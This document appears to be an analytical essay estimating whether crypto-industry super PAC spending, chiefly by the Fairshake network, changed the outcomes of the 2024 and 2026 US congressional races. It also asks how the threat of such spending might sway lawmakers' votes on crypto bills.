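This comparison shows that Brown was already vulnerable before the crypto ads arrived. An ordinary Democrat would have lost Ohio badly in 2024. To win, Brown had to run more than 11 points ahead of his party's presidential candidate, but he ran only 7.5 points ahead. No Democrat won a Senate race that year in a state that Trump carried by more than six points. In a survey of more than 3,700 Ohio voters reported by Newsday, about four in ten said that party control of the Senate was the most important factor in their vote. Those voters were unlikely to respond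 to an ad about Moreno's business career.

The comparison can't show how far Brown would have run ahead of Harris without the ads. Jon Tester, the Montana Democrat, is a useful parallel because Fairshake had also named him as a possible target but ended up staying out of his race. He ran about 13 points ahead of Harris and lost by about seven. If Brown had also run 13 points ahead of her, he would have won narrowly. Montana is a small state with a long history of split-ticket voting, so this is weak evidence, but it means that Brown's strong showing doesn't establish whether the ads changed the result.

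The timing of the ads makes it harder to credit Fairshake with the result. Its Republican affiliate, Defend American Jobs, began its main campaign in mid-August and ran its last broadcast ad on October 1, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark Money on TV in the 2024 Elections* (2025). That was a week before early voting opened and five weeks before election day. The polls barely moved while the ads ran. Brown led by four points in a poll released on August 1 and by two in one released on September 6, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Senate, Ohio election, 2024*. The Hill's *Moreno looks to close the gap on Sherrod Brown in Ohio* reported that a New York Times/Siena poll had him ahead by four again in late September, when nearly all the crypto money had been spent.

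The margin shifted 7.6 points toward Moreno between that poll and the result. The same poll had Trump ahead by six points in Ohio, and he won by 11.1, so the presidential race, where Fairshake ran no ads, shifted about five points in the same direction. Either the poll missed some Republicans or undecided voters returned to their party late, and both would have happened without the crypto network. The remaining 2.5 points of Moreno's shift are well within a poll's usual error.

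PBS's *Republicans move closer to Senate control as Trump-backed Bernie Moreno defeats incumbent* (2024) gives a different account, in which Moreno and his allies "consistently outspent" the Democrats and wore down Brown's popularity. The spending figures don't fit this very well. NBC News reported in *Democrats’ advertising advantage evaporates in key Ohio Senate race* that Democrats spent $78.5 million on ads in the race from March through August, while Republicans spent $59 million. Republicans then spent about twice as much as Democrats in September, and more than $25 million of their $70 million came from Defend American Jobs. Even so, Ridout and colleagues found that more ads ran for Brown than for Moreno between September 1 and election day. Brown's own campaign bought many of his ads, at the lower rates candidates pay.

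### From dollars to votes

Sides and colleagues estimate that television ads in a Senate race cost about $200 for each vote gained. At that price, $40.1 million would have bought Moreno about 200,000 votes. If each voter whom the ads persuaded switched from Brown to Moreno, each switch changed the margin by two votes, so 103,217 switches would have accounted for all of it. By this estimate, crypto money decided the race, winning Moreno nearly twice as many votes as he needed.

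The calculation is wrong, mainly because the $200 figure assumes average prices from 2016. In Ohio, that figure works out to roughly $700 per ad. Defend American Jobs spent more than $25 million in September and ran 13,169 broadcast ads from September 1, or about $1,900 per ad. The true price was somewhat lower, since part of the money went to cable, radio and digital ads. Outside groups generally pay high prices for ads. Figures in Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump and Harris Even in TV Ad Spots This Past Week* (2024) imply that groups supporting Republican Senate candidates paid about $1,300 per ad, while the candidates themselves paid about $500. Much of the rest of the $40.1 million paid for ads in August, and Sides and colleagues found that summer ads have no effect on the result.

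It is better to count ads. What matters to a voter is the number that run in the local market, so assume that the 13,169 ads were spread evenly over Ohio's six largest television markets and that every Ohio voter lived in one of them. Each voter's market then had about 2,195 of the ads. Using the two Senate estimates, and the 5.51 million votes that Brown and Moreno got between them,

$$21.95 \times 0.038\% \times 5.51\text{ million} \approx 46{,}000,$$

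$$21.95 \times 0.055\% \times 5.51\text{ million} \approx 66{,}000.$$

This is about half of what Brown needed. Without the ads, Moreno would still have won by roughly 75,000 to 115,000 votes. Even at the top of its statistical range, the larger estimate is only about 90,000 persuaded voters.

Kalla and Broockman's figures lead to the same conclusion. A campaign that contacted all 5.7 million of Ohio's Senate voters would have gained about 7,000 votes if it persuaded 1 in 800 of them, and about 33,000 if it persuaded 1 in 175.

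Some things could make the true effect larger. The ads may have run mostly in the biggest cities, where more people would have seen each one. Moreno was also much less well known than Brown, and ads probably do more for a candidate about whom voters have no firm opinion. On the other hand, the ads stopped five weeks before the election. Sides and colleagues found that September ads count about as much as October ones, but Kalla and Broockman's evidence on fading suggests they might count for less. Overall, Moreno would probably have won without the crypto money, though a result the other way isn't out of the question. (Brown won the state's other Senate seat in 2026, against even more of it.)

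Defend American Jobs was also only one of several groups helping Moreno, and its ads were not the last to run. It ran a sixth of the pro-Republican ads in Ohio after September 1. The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC close to the party's Senate leaders, ran 31,132, more than twice as many as Defend American Jobs, and all of them mentioned policies on transgender people. If the ads did beat Brown, the whole Republican effort was responsible.

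### Michigan and Arizona

The same method gives a more favourable result for Fairshake in Michigan. Slotkin won by 19,006 votes, or 0.3 points, according to Brookings' *President-elect Trump's short coattails*. Her opponent, Mike Rogers, would have won if 9,504 of her voters had chosen him instead. The network's Democratic affiliate, Protect Progress, ran a total of 7,439 broadcast ads in Michigan and Arizona from September 1. It spent about the same in both states, so the table is based on the assumption that half of the ads ran in each.

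| Senate race | Network's ads from September 1 | Markets assumed | Votes the ads may have moved | Votes needed to change the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio | 13,169 | 6 | 46,000–66,000 | 103,000 |
| Michigan | About 3,700 | 5 | 15,000–22,000 | 9,500 |
| Arizona | About 3,700 | 2 | 23,000–33,000 | 40,000 |

Michigan is the only one of the three races where the estimated effect is larger than the margin needed to change the result. Because the race was so close, the money spent there, a quarter of the Ohio budget, may have done more to decide who sat in the Senate than the Ohio campaign did.

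The Michigan estimate is still uncertain. Rogers received 122,956 fewer votes in the state than Trump. Many of the Trump voters who didn't vote for Rogers probably didn't vote for a senator at all, and an ad praising Slotkin doesn't obviously explain that. The industry also gained little by helping Slotkin, because Rogers had presented himself as a friend of crypto too.

In Arizona, Gallego won by about 80,000 votes and got 93,475 more votes than Harris. He faced Kari Lake, who had lost the 2022 race for governor, and he led in most polls throughout the campaign. The ads could account for a good part of his margin, but probably not all of it.

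All these estimates assume that nobody would have replaced the crypto money, which is doubtful in races that both parties badly wanted to win. If Protect Progress had stayed out of Michigan, other Democratic groups might have moved money there from safer states. In Ohio, $40 million from crypto donors may have let the Senate Leadership Fund spend more elsewhere. The fund ran 16,620 ads in Pennsylvania, where the Republican won the Senate race by 0.2 points. No public evidence shows that it moved money for this reason, but if it did, crypto's most important effect in 2024 was in Pennsylvania, even though the crypto network bought no Senate ads there.

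The 18 House districts averaged about 960 ads each. If each district lay within one television market, those ads would have added 0.8 to 0.9 points to the incumbent's vote share, enough to decide the race for a member who won by less than about 1.7 points. Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, is the only one of the 13 winners whose margin was close to that. His district includes parts of several markets, so the effect on his race was probably smaller.

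### California

In California's Senate primary, all candidates appear on one ballot and the top two advance to November, whatever their party. Adam Schiff, a better-funded Democratic congressman, was the favourite. Porter was competing for second place against Steve Garvey, a Republican and former baseball star who raised little money.

Fairshake began running ads against Porter in February 2024, a few weeks before the March 5 vote. The Institute of Governmental Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, polled the race in early January, before the ads, and again in late February, while they were running.

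| | Early January | Late February | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schiff | 21% | 25% | 32% |
| Garvey | 13% | 27% | 32% |
| Porter | 17% | 19% | 15% |

Porter's support rose slightly between the two polls, but Garvey's doubled, which ruined her chances. The ads may partly explain why she finished four points below the later poll, but she would have missed the runoff by a wide margin even with those four points.

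Garvey's rise owed a lot to Schiff. Schiff's campaign spent millions of dollars on ads that called Garvey too conservative for California and presented him as the main rival. To a Republican voter this was a recommendation. Schiff had a good reason to want Garvey in second place, because a Republican would be much easier to beat in November than Porter, who could have competed for the same Democratic voters with money of her own. Porter complained about the tactic at the time. (She then tried something similar, with ads that drew attention to a different Republican, in the hope of splitting Garvey's vote.)

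Fairshake is very unlikely to have decided the race, because Porter finished about 1.2 million votes behind Garvey. Democrats who switched from Porter to Schiff did not add to Garvey's total, so the ads would have had to take nearly all of those votes away from Porter to change the result. Fairshake would have spent less than $9 per vote. Persuasion is cheaper in primaries than in general elections, but no study suggests that it is anywhere near that cheap.

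Porter hadn't taken any real position on the industry, according to Mueller, and some crypto insiders wondered why Fairshake spent $10 million against her. One person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's discussions said the network entered some races for the headline, "because they knew it might be a sure thing." Porter was in second place in early January, so her loss wasn't yet certain. By the time the ads began, though, Garvey was climbing in the polls and Schiff had far more money than she did.

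### House primaries with AIPAC

Mueller's main finding is that 61 of the 65 congressional races Fairshake's three committees entered also had money from the pro-Israel group AIPAC, through its super PAC, ordinary PAC or employees. Much of that overlap could be expected by chance. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates and about 470 seats in Congress were up for election, so a committee choosing races at random would have overlapped with AIPAC in around three-quarters of them, or 50 of the 65. Fairshake calls any alignment a coincidence, but a second insider told Mueller that the network was "pretty much just drafting off of" AIPAC.

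The dates say more than the count. In three prominent primaries, AIPAC's super PAC, the United Democracy Project, was there weeks earlier.

| Primary | United Democracy Project | Fairshake network | Primary date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indiana's 8th district | $1.53 million from April 4 | $0.50 million from May 1 | May 7 |
| Jamaal Bowman, New York | $9.87 million from May 13 | $2.08 million from June 14 | June 25 |
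| Cori Bush, Missouri | $5.24 million from May 29 | $1.41 million from July 24 | August 6 |

(For Bowman and Bush, the sums cover only spending against them. AIPAC's super PAC spent several million dollars more in support of their opponents.)

Fairshake's money almost certainly made no difference in Bowman's race. An Emerson College poll in early June, before the network's first ad, had him 17 points behind George Latimer, and he lost by about 17 points. AIPAC-funded ads had been running for several weeks by then, so they could have affected the poll. Bowman also had problems of his own making, including a guilty plea for setting off a fire alarm in a congressional building, and Latimer was a popular county executive.

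Bush's race was closer. She lost by about 7,000 votes, so she would have won if about 3,500 of the winner's voters had chosen her instead. For Fairshake's $1.41 million to have been decisive, it had to move those voters at about $400 each. That is possible, since Sides and colleagues estimate that even a general-election vote for the Senate costs about $200. But AIPAC had already spent eight weeks making the race competitive when Fairshake joined. If either committee's money was necessary to defeat Bush, it was more likely AIPAC's, because AIPAC spent nearly four times as much against her and voters had far more time to see its ads.

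Other primaries are better evidence of the crypto network's influence. Mueller found close House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington where Fairshake's network spent earlier and far more than AIPAC. In Arizona's 3rd district, Protect Progress spent more than $1 million supporting Yassamin Ansari, a former vice mayor of Phoenix, in the Democratic primary. After a recount, she beat Raquel Terán, a former state party chair, by 39 votes out of more than 40,000.

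The margin was 39 votes, so the ads decided the nomination if they changed the minds of even 20 voters. A million dollars of advertising in a low-turnout primary very likely did that, and in such a Democratic district, winning the nomination effectively meant winning the seat. In a race that close, plenty of other things were decisive too, from a single endorsement to a good weekend of knocking on doors. But although the race got little attention outside Arizona, it is the one where Fairshake's money most clearly changed who went to Congress in 2024.

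## How did the crypto method fare in 2026?

In the 2026 midterms, the same network repeated its method with more money. Fairshake won about nine in ten of the races it entered, as it had in 2024. But it lost three of its four competitive general elections, including its most expensive race, in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite about $64 million in crypto spending.

The political climate had turned against the candidates it backed in those four races, who were all Republicans. In 2024, Republicans won the national vote for the House by 2.6 percentage points. In 2026, Democrats won it by 14.2 points, a swing of almost 17. They gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. (Seats that only one party contests distort the national vote a little, but not enough to change the picture.)

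### What 86 wins in 93 races means

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close they looked beforehand. She counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rated it a toss-up or only leaning toward one side, and a primary as competitive if the polls were close. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was favoured and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

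That makes 84 wins in 92 races, which differs slightly from the network's own count. A late result or a different way of counting primaries and runoffs could explain the difference.

Now suppose that the ads had no effect, so that favourites won anyway and competitive races were coin tosses. The expected win rate would be

$$\frac{74 + \tfrac{1}{2}(18)}{92} = \frac{83}{92} \approx 90\%.$$

Fairshake actually won 84 of 92 races, or 91%. That is one more win than would be expected if its ads had no effect. Even if it had lost all 18 competitive races, it could still have announced a win rate of 80%.

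The competitive races alone aren't strong evidence either. Fairshake won 10 of 18, and 18 coin tosses produce ten or more heads about 41% of the time. It would have needed 13 wins for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

Forecasters take money into account, so early crypto spending could have turned a few close primaries into safe ones. But the industry's many purchases of about $150,000 were too small to make a seat safe.

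White also found that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had backed losers. This figure has the opposite problem, because it depends heavily on Ohio. Fairshake spent $58.6 million on the three competitive general elections it lost, including about $56 million in Ohio. Crypto committees also spent almost $18 million on the losing side of competitive primaries. Without Ohio, the share that backed losers falls from about half to about a fifth.

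### The Ohio rematch

JD Vance had given up the seat to become vice president, and in January 2025 Ohio's governor appointed Jon Husted, a fellow Republican, to replace him. The November 2026 special election was for the last two years of Vance's term (Stevenson 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*).

In late September, after months of speculation, Fairshake announced that it would spend $30 million to keep Brown out of the Senate. *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* (Davis-Diver, 2026) presents this as revenge on Senate Democrats for blocking the CLARITY Act. Brown had lost his seat two years earlier, so he had no vote on the bill, and he had since softened his tone on crypto. Davis-Diver also gives a more practical motive, that Brown would probably have a large role in overseeing the industry if he returned. Husted was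 a vocal supporter of the bill.

The network soon spent far more than it had announced. *Crypto PACs spend big on Ohio Senate race* (Tomlin, 2026) reports that its Republican affiliate, Defend American Jobs, put about $24 million into the race in September, with $18.6 million supporting Husted and $5.7 million opposing Brown. By October 21 the committee's total had passed $46 million, already more than it spent in Ohio in 2024, and the Winklevoss twins' committee, the Digital Freedom Fund, had added $5.9 million. White reported the morning after the election that all crypto committees together had spent about $64 million, nearly five times what the industry spent on any other race that year.

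Brown won by 250,273 votes, 50.2% to 44.9%. The race looked closer in early reports because he led by only 1.9 points when CNN called it. He would have won even if Husted had received every vote that went to the Libertarian and the independent on the ballot.

The polls show no clear movement toward Husted while the ads ran. New York Times/Siena polls had Husted ahead by three points in June, Brown ahead by three in late September, and Brown ahead by five in the last week. Beacon Research and Shaw & Company polls had Brown ahead among registered voters by eight points in August and seven in October. Changes of this size are within the usual polling error, so the ads could have shifted support by a point or two without the polls detecting it.

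### Ohio in 2024 and 2026

Brown's two races look like a natural experiment, with the same candidate, state and crypto network. But too much else had changed.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sitting senator | Brown, elected three times | Husted, appointed in 2025 |
| Crypto money against Brown or for his opponent | $40.1 million | About $64 million |
| Main period of crypto ads | Mid-August to October 1 | September and October |
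| National House vote | Republicans by 2.6 points | Democrats by 14.2 points |
| Top Democrat on the Ohio ballot | Kamala Harris, lost by 11.2 points | Amy Acton, won by 8.5 points |
| Brown's result | Lost by 3.6 points | Won by 5.3 points |
| Brown compared with that Democrat | 7.6 points better | 3.1 points worse |

Incumbency probably helped Husted less than it helps most senators. He had never won a Senate election, and in a September poll by Bowling Green State University, a quarter of likely voters thought Brown still held the seat.

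The national swing is the most obvious explanation for Brown's win. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. In the exit poll, 57% of Ohio voters disapproved of the president, and 85% of them chose Brown. Trump's 2024 voters still outnumbered Harris's, 49% to 43%, but one in ten Trump voters chose Brown. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) credits Brown's focus on the cost of living, which may have helped him win over some of those Trump voters.

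Other Democrats did well in Ohio without facing a $64 million crypto campaign. The party won every statewide office on the ballot except auditor. Brown got 2.35 million votes, and the Democratic candidates for secretary of state, attorney general and treasurer each got about 2.34 million. He seems to have received mostly the normal Democratic vote for that year.

Bonica (2026), in *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates*, found the same pattern in ten key states, where statewide candidates finished on average only 1.3 points away from their party's combined House vote in the state. He attributes the Democratic wave mainly to higher Democratic turnout and the partisan makeup of each district, rather than to individual candidates' qualities.

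Brown ran well ahead of Harris in 2024, but in 2026 he ran behind Acton, his party's candidate for governor. The crypto money might have hurt him, but the gap could also have other causes. Acton's opponent, the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, may have been weaker than Brown's opponent, Husted. Brown had also needed many Trump voters to come close to winning in 2024, and in 2026 other Democrats were winning some of those voters too, which left him less room to outperform them.

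Brown's win also doesn't prove that the ads were useless. At the 2024 price of about $1,900 per ad, $64 million would buy roughly 33,700 ads, or 5,600 in each of Ohio's six largest television markets. Using Sides and colleagues' two estimates for Senate races, and the 4.46 million votes that Brown and Husted got between them,

$$56 \times 0.038\% \times 4.46\text{ million} \approx 95{,}000,$$

$$56 \times 0.055\% \times 4.46\text{ million} \approx 137{,}000.$$

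Husted needed about 125,000 of Brown's voters to switch to him. If these estimates are right, the crypto ads cut Brown's margin roughly in half, and he would have won by 9 to 11 points without them. The estimates are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that a voter's thousandth ad is as persuasive as the first. Another reason to doubt them is Bonica's estimate that the gap in quality between James Talarico, a very strong Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, and Ken Paxton, a scandal-ridden Republican, moved only about 3% of voters. Advertising for an ordinary candidate is unlikely to have moved many more.

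In 2024 the crypto money and the national mood both favoured Brown's opponent, so his defeat can't show how much each contributed. In 2026 they favoured opposite sides, and the mood was stronger. Comparing the two years can't separate their effects either, because incumbency, turnout, Brown's opponent and the size of the crypto campaign all changed.

Crypto also supplied only part of the money. In all, outside groups spent more than $200 million for Husted and $97 million for Brown. Brown's own campaign had spent $64 million by mid-October, compared with $16 million by Husted's. Candidates pay lower ad rates than outside groups, so each dollar a campaign spent on ads bought more airtime.

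### Nebraska, Wisconsin and Michigan

Fairshake's one win in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader. Pete Ricketts, the Republican incumbent, kept his seat. He sits on the Senate Banking Committee and had voted for the CLARITY Act. Osborn had also spoken positively about crypto, so Fairshake was protecting a proven ally rather than defeating a critic.

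Of the network's general-election campaigns in 2026, this one is the most likely to have changed the result. Osborn had lost to Nebraska's other senator, Deb Fischer, by less than seven points in 2024. If half of the national swing toward Democrats had carried over to him, he would have beaten an opponent as strong as Fischer. But as an independent he may not have benefited much from a Democratic wave, and Ricketts, a wealthy former governor, could have been harder to beat than Fischer. Fairshake says it was the biggest spender in the race, which makes an effect more plausible but doesn't show how large it was.

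The loss in Wisconsin's 1st District cost the industry much less but may have hurt it more. Bryan Steil, the Republican incumbent, chaired the House subcommittee that handles digital assets. Crypto committees spent $1.9 million supporting him and opposing the Democrat, Mitchell Berman, who won. That amount would buy about 1,000 television ads at the price Fairshake's affiliate paid in Ohio in 2024. That many ads would add about 0.8 points of vote share, by Sides and colleagues' estimate for House races. Nationally, the Democrats' share of the House vote rose by nine points.

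Bill Huizenga, a Republican in Michigan's 4th District whom Fairshake had supported in 2024 with one of its standard $100,000 purchases, also lost. Defending an incumbent like Huizenga can go from cheap to expensive within two years, and no committee could have protected every ally who was suddenly in danger.

Spending heavily did not guarantee a win, even in House races. By the morning after the election, Fairshake had won three of the six House races in which it had spent at least $1 million, according to *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026).

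Other crypto committees did no better. Grigera Naón reported that they backed Republican Senate candidates in Texas, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost. Crypto committees as a whole were on the winning side in only one of eight competitive general elections. They took the side that would help Republicans in all eight, so their choice of candidates best explains this record. In 2024 Fairshake had supported both Democrats and Republicans in close House and Senate races. If it had done so again, it would probably have been on the winning side more often, whether or not its ads changed any votes.

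### Better results in primaries

Primaries are a fairer test of the money because the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing between the parties matters much less. Crypto did better in them. Crypto committees spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million (64%) backed winners. By subtraction, Fairshake itself won nine of 14 races.

The Texas Tribune (2026) found that crypto committees had spent at least $28 million early in the primaries, up from about $22 million at the same point two years before.

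Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, was one of the successes. Fairshake had bought $100,000 of ads for him in 2024. In 2026, crypto committees spent nearly $8 million to help him win the primary for an open Senate seat, and he won the seat in November. They also backed Barry Moore, who won the Republican Senate primary in Alabama, and three Democrats who won House primaries: Christian Menefee in Texas, Adrian Boafo in Maryland and Jasmine Clark in Georgia.

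The largest failure was in the Illinois Senate primary in March. Fairshake spent about $10 million attacking Juliana Stratton, the state's lieutenant governor, and she won by nearly eight points. That race accounts for more than half of the money that crypto committees spent on the losing side of competitive primaries. Without it, 81% of the money would have been spent on the winning side.

The network spent the money only on opposing Stratton. In a primary with several candidates, an attack can drive voters away from one candidate without uniting them behind another. Stratton also had the support of Governor JB Pritzker, which gave her ways to answer the ads that a little-known candidate would have lacked.

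Crypto committees also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in Illinois's 7th District. According to White in *Issue 103*, the campaigns against Ford and Stratton made up 90% of the industry's spending in the state. The committees spent another $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida. Ford and Gilbert won their primaries too, and all three Democrats won in November. The three failed campaigns accounted for almost $15 million of the nearly $18 million that crypto committees lost in competitive primaries.

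By contrast, the industry's known successes came mostly from supporting candidates it wanted to elect. It may be easier to introduce a friendly candidate to voters than to turn them against one they already like. But the industry may have chosen promising candidates to support and unusually strong ones to attack, which would produce the same pattern even if the ads had no effect.

In four races that had looked like safe or likely wins, candidates whom crypto committees had helped through their primaries lost the general election.

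### How the industry explains the results

Fairshake publicly emphasised its many wins and said little about Ohio. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, told Lang and Price that the network was proud to have helped Ricketts "weather the waves of a hard-fought cycle". He added that members of the new Congress could "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress".

Others in the industry pointed to its gains since 2024. Congress had passed a law on stablecoins, crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency, and many of the lawmakers who supported it had received help from the industry. Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, said before the results that the change in crypto's position over two years was "night and day". This is a reasonable defence of the overall strategy, since the donors wanted laws rather than a high win rate. But it doesn't show whether the money won elections, and the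 stablecoin law came before the 2026 losses.

Some people who follow the industry were less cheerful. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, wrote that the results were "souring the political environment for crypto". Lang and Price found lobbyists asking whether the industry had backed the right candidates. Cryptocurrency prices fell overnight but recovered the next day.

The Democratic wave is a good explanation for the defeats of Husted, Steil and Huizenga. But Fairshake didn't allow for national conditions in 2024, when it said that Brown was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". If the wave explains why Brown won in 2026 despite the $64 million spent to stop him, the Republican year of 2024 can explain much of why he lost after $40 million was spent against him.

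## How can such money influence lawmakers without changing an election?

A network that wants laws passed can win votes in Congress in three ways. It can elect people who already agree with it, reward incumbents with friendly ads to keep or win their support, and frighten lawmakers who think they might be its next target. Only the first requires the money to change an election result, and the third can work even if the network never spends the money.

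### Allies and rewards

In Florida's 2025 special elections, crypto super PACs spent $1.67 million on Randy Fine and more than half a million dollars on Jimmy Patronis, both Republicans who won. Both men went on to vote for the CLARITY Act and for the GENIUS Act, the 2025 law on stablecoins. Almost any Republican from those districts would have voted the same way, since no House Republican voted against the CLARITY Act and only 12 voted against the GENIUS Act. The votes are therefore weak evidence for White's claim, in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend on the midterms*, that the return on this investment was immediate.

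Most comparisons of donations and votes have the same problem. Donors prefer lawmakers who already agree with them or who sit on the committees that write their bills, so donations and votes are correlated even when the money has no effect. By early 2026, crypto executives had given $543,000 to support French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee and already agreed with them.

Mark Warner of Virginia had received $311,600 from crypto executives by White's count, more than any other Democrat. He had voted reliably for crypto bills and was a key negotiator on the CLARITY Act, but he did not vote to advance it when it reached the Senate floor in September 2026.

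Candidates may change what they say in the hope of a reward. Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican, said in 2017 that he was "not a big fan of Bitcoin" and linked it to human trafficking. By 2024 he was presenting himself as a friend of the industry. White suspects that he wanted its money, though he was also following his party.

Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the effect of crypto money on votes in Congress. Studies of other industries have had mixed results. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, reviewed many that found no significant effect of donations on roll-call votes. But such studies can't detect the effect of money that donors only threatened to give, because they count the money that donors gave.

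### The part of the iceberg under water

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) starts from the puzzle of why the American sugar industry gave so little to politicians if donations buy favours. In 1998, federal subsidies and import barriers were worth about $1 billion a year to US sugar producers, but the industry's political committees gave only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle.

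A lawmaker may support an industry partly to stop it from funding an opponent. Suppose an interest group offers $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to help. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so she would do as much for the group as if it had paid her $12,000.

In the simplest version of the model, voters dislike favours to the industry, and each candidate's standing depends on the difference between the two candidates' favours and the difference between their campaign funds. Let $\tau_A$ be the favours that candidate $A$ promises, measured by the campaign money needed to win back the votes they cost. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the group's gifts to the two candidates, and $T$ the most it can threaten to give. Candidate $A$ agrees as long as

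$$-\tau_A + m_A - m_B \;\geq\; -T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau_A \leq T + m_A - m_B.$$

With $T = 10{,}000$, $m_A = 2{,}000$ and $m_B = 0$, candidate $A$ offers up to $12,000 worth of favours. Candidate $B$, who receives no gift, offers up to $8,000 worth, by the same formula with the letters swapped. If the group makes no gifts, each candidate still offers $10,000 worth. An outsider who looked up the donations would find none and might conclude that the group had no influence.

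A group that can win favours through threats may still give money, because a gift moves favours from the likely loser to the likely winner, who is more able to deliver them. Chamon and Kaplan therefore predict that groups with a narrow aim will give mainly to candidates who are sure to win and will rely on threats in close races. Donations in House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit this prediction, and such groups rarely gave to both sides of the same race. This evidence is indirect, since donors might also support sure winners to get meetings with them.

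Legal limits kept $T$ small for ordinary PACs. Eleven sugar committees each had at least $10,000 in reserve, so together they could threaten any House member with $110,000. Because they could use the same reserve against any member, it counts once for each of the 435 seats. The threats therefore total about $48 million, 40 times what the committees actually gave to House candidates.

A super PAC can spend as much as it has. In early 2026, crypto super PACs had spent about $3 million on the coming elections and held $221 million. When a Senate committee advanced the CLARITY Act in January, Fortune (2026) described the vote as a sign of the industry's "newfound sway" and mentioned its reserve of nearly $200 million in the same sentence. However, the committee had split along party lines, so the money hadn't visibly changed any Democrat's vote.

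In the model, every candidate knows exactly what the group will do, so the group never has to carry out a threat. Real lawmakers have to guess, and they would soon stop fearing a network that never attacked anyone. The $40.1 million that Fairshake's affiliate spent in Ohio in 2024 was partly a demonstration for the rest of Congress. Its value as a demonstration depended on whether lawmakers believed the spending had defeated Sherrod Brown, not on whether it actually had.

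### How much fear is enough?

The following numbers are invented. A lawmaker is deciding whether to vote against an industry's bill. She thinks that a no vote would add 5 percentage points to the chance that the industry's network will target her, and that a campaign against her would cut her chance of re-election by 10 points. Her expected loss is

$$0.05 \times 10 = 0.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

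The lawmaker gives in only if voting for the bill would lose her less than half a point of support at home. That is a small margin, but most votes on technical subjects lose a lawmaker almost no support, because hardly any voters hear about them.

Now suppose the network publicly loses some expensive races, and she decides that its ads would cut her chances by only 2 points. Her expected loss falls to 0.1 points. Or suppose the ads seem as dangerous as before, but voters have begun to care about the issue, so siding with the industry hurts her chances more.

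| Cost at home of siding with the industry | If she fears a 10-point loss | If she fears a 2-point loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 points (few voters notice) | Gives in | Gives in |
| 0.3 points (some voters mind) | Gives in | Refuses |
| 0.8 points (many voters mind) | Refuses | Refuses |

Even a weakened network keeps its influence over votes that few people follow. It loses influence first on the bills that get the most attention, which tend to be the ones its donors most want.

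Voters' attention can restrain politicians. In *Sleeping with the enemy?*, Espinosa, Galletta and colleagues (2025) studied members of Congress with ties to foreign governments after events that made those ties embarrassing. Members with strong ties lost campaign donations from their own area and became less willing than others to praise the country they were tied to in speeches. Crypto companies are not foreign governments, but a lawmaker whose crypto backers are unpopular faces a similar choice about whether to defend them.

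The 5% chance also depends on how many other lawmakers oppose the bill. Suppose the network can afford five large campaigns and 100 lawmakers oppose its bill, so each has a 5% chance of becoming a target. If 90 give in, each of the remaining ten has a 50% chance, and the expected loss rises from half a point to 5 points. If all 100 give in, the network has changed 100 votes without spending anything. The threat is therefore weaker against a party that votes together than against a few isolated critics.

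The threat also works only if giving in protects the lawmaker from attack. If the network would attack her anyway, voting no doesn't increase her risk, so she may as well vote as she likes.

### Five votes on crypto

Congress has held enough votes on crypto to test this roughly. In May 2024, the House passed FIT21, a bill that would have moved much of crypto oversight from the SEC to a smaller regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The Senate never voted on it. The GENIUS Act became law in July 2025. The CLARITY Act, FIT21's successor, would also have given the CFTC most of the control, which critics saw as a way to avoid strict supervision, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

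| Vote | Democrats for | Democrats against | Republicans for | Republicans against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIT21, House, May 2024 | 71 | 133 | 208 | 3 |
| GENIUS Act, Senate, June 2025 | 18 | 28 | 50 | 2 |
| GENIUS Act, House, July 2025 | 102 | 110 | 206 | 12 |
| CLARITY Act, House, July 2025 | 78 | 134 | 216 | 0 |
| CLARITY Act, Senate, September 2026 | 0 | 46 | 49 | 4 |

(Independents who sit with the Democrats count as Democrats. The last vote was on whether to take up the bill, which needed 60 votes.)

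FIT21 and the CLARITY Act make the best comparison because the House considered both bills, on the same subject, one before Brown's defeat and one after. The share of House Democrats in support rose from 35% for FIT21 to 37% for the CLARITY Act, a much smaller increase than his defeat should have produced if it had terrified them.

This doesn't prove that the money had no effect. By the time the House voted on FIT21, Katie Porter had lost her Senate primary and Fairshake had announced its large reserve, so some of the 71 Democrats may already have been afraid. President Trump's family had also gone into the crypto business by 2025, which made a friendly vote more awkward for Democrats even if their fear of the industry's money had grown.

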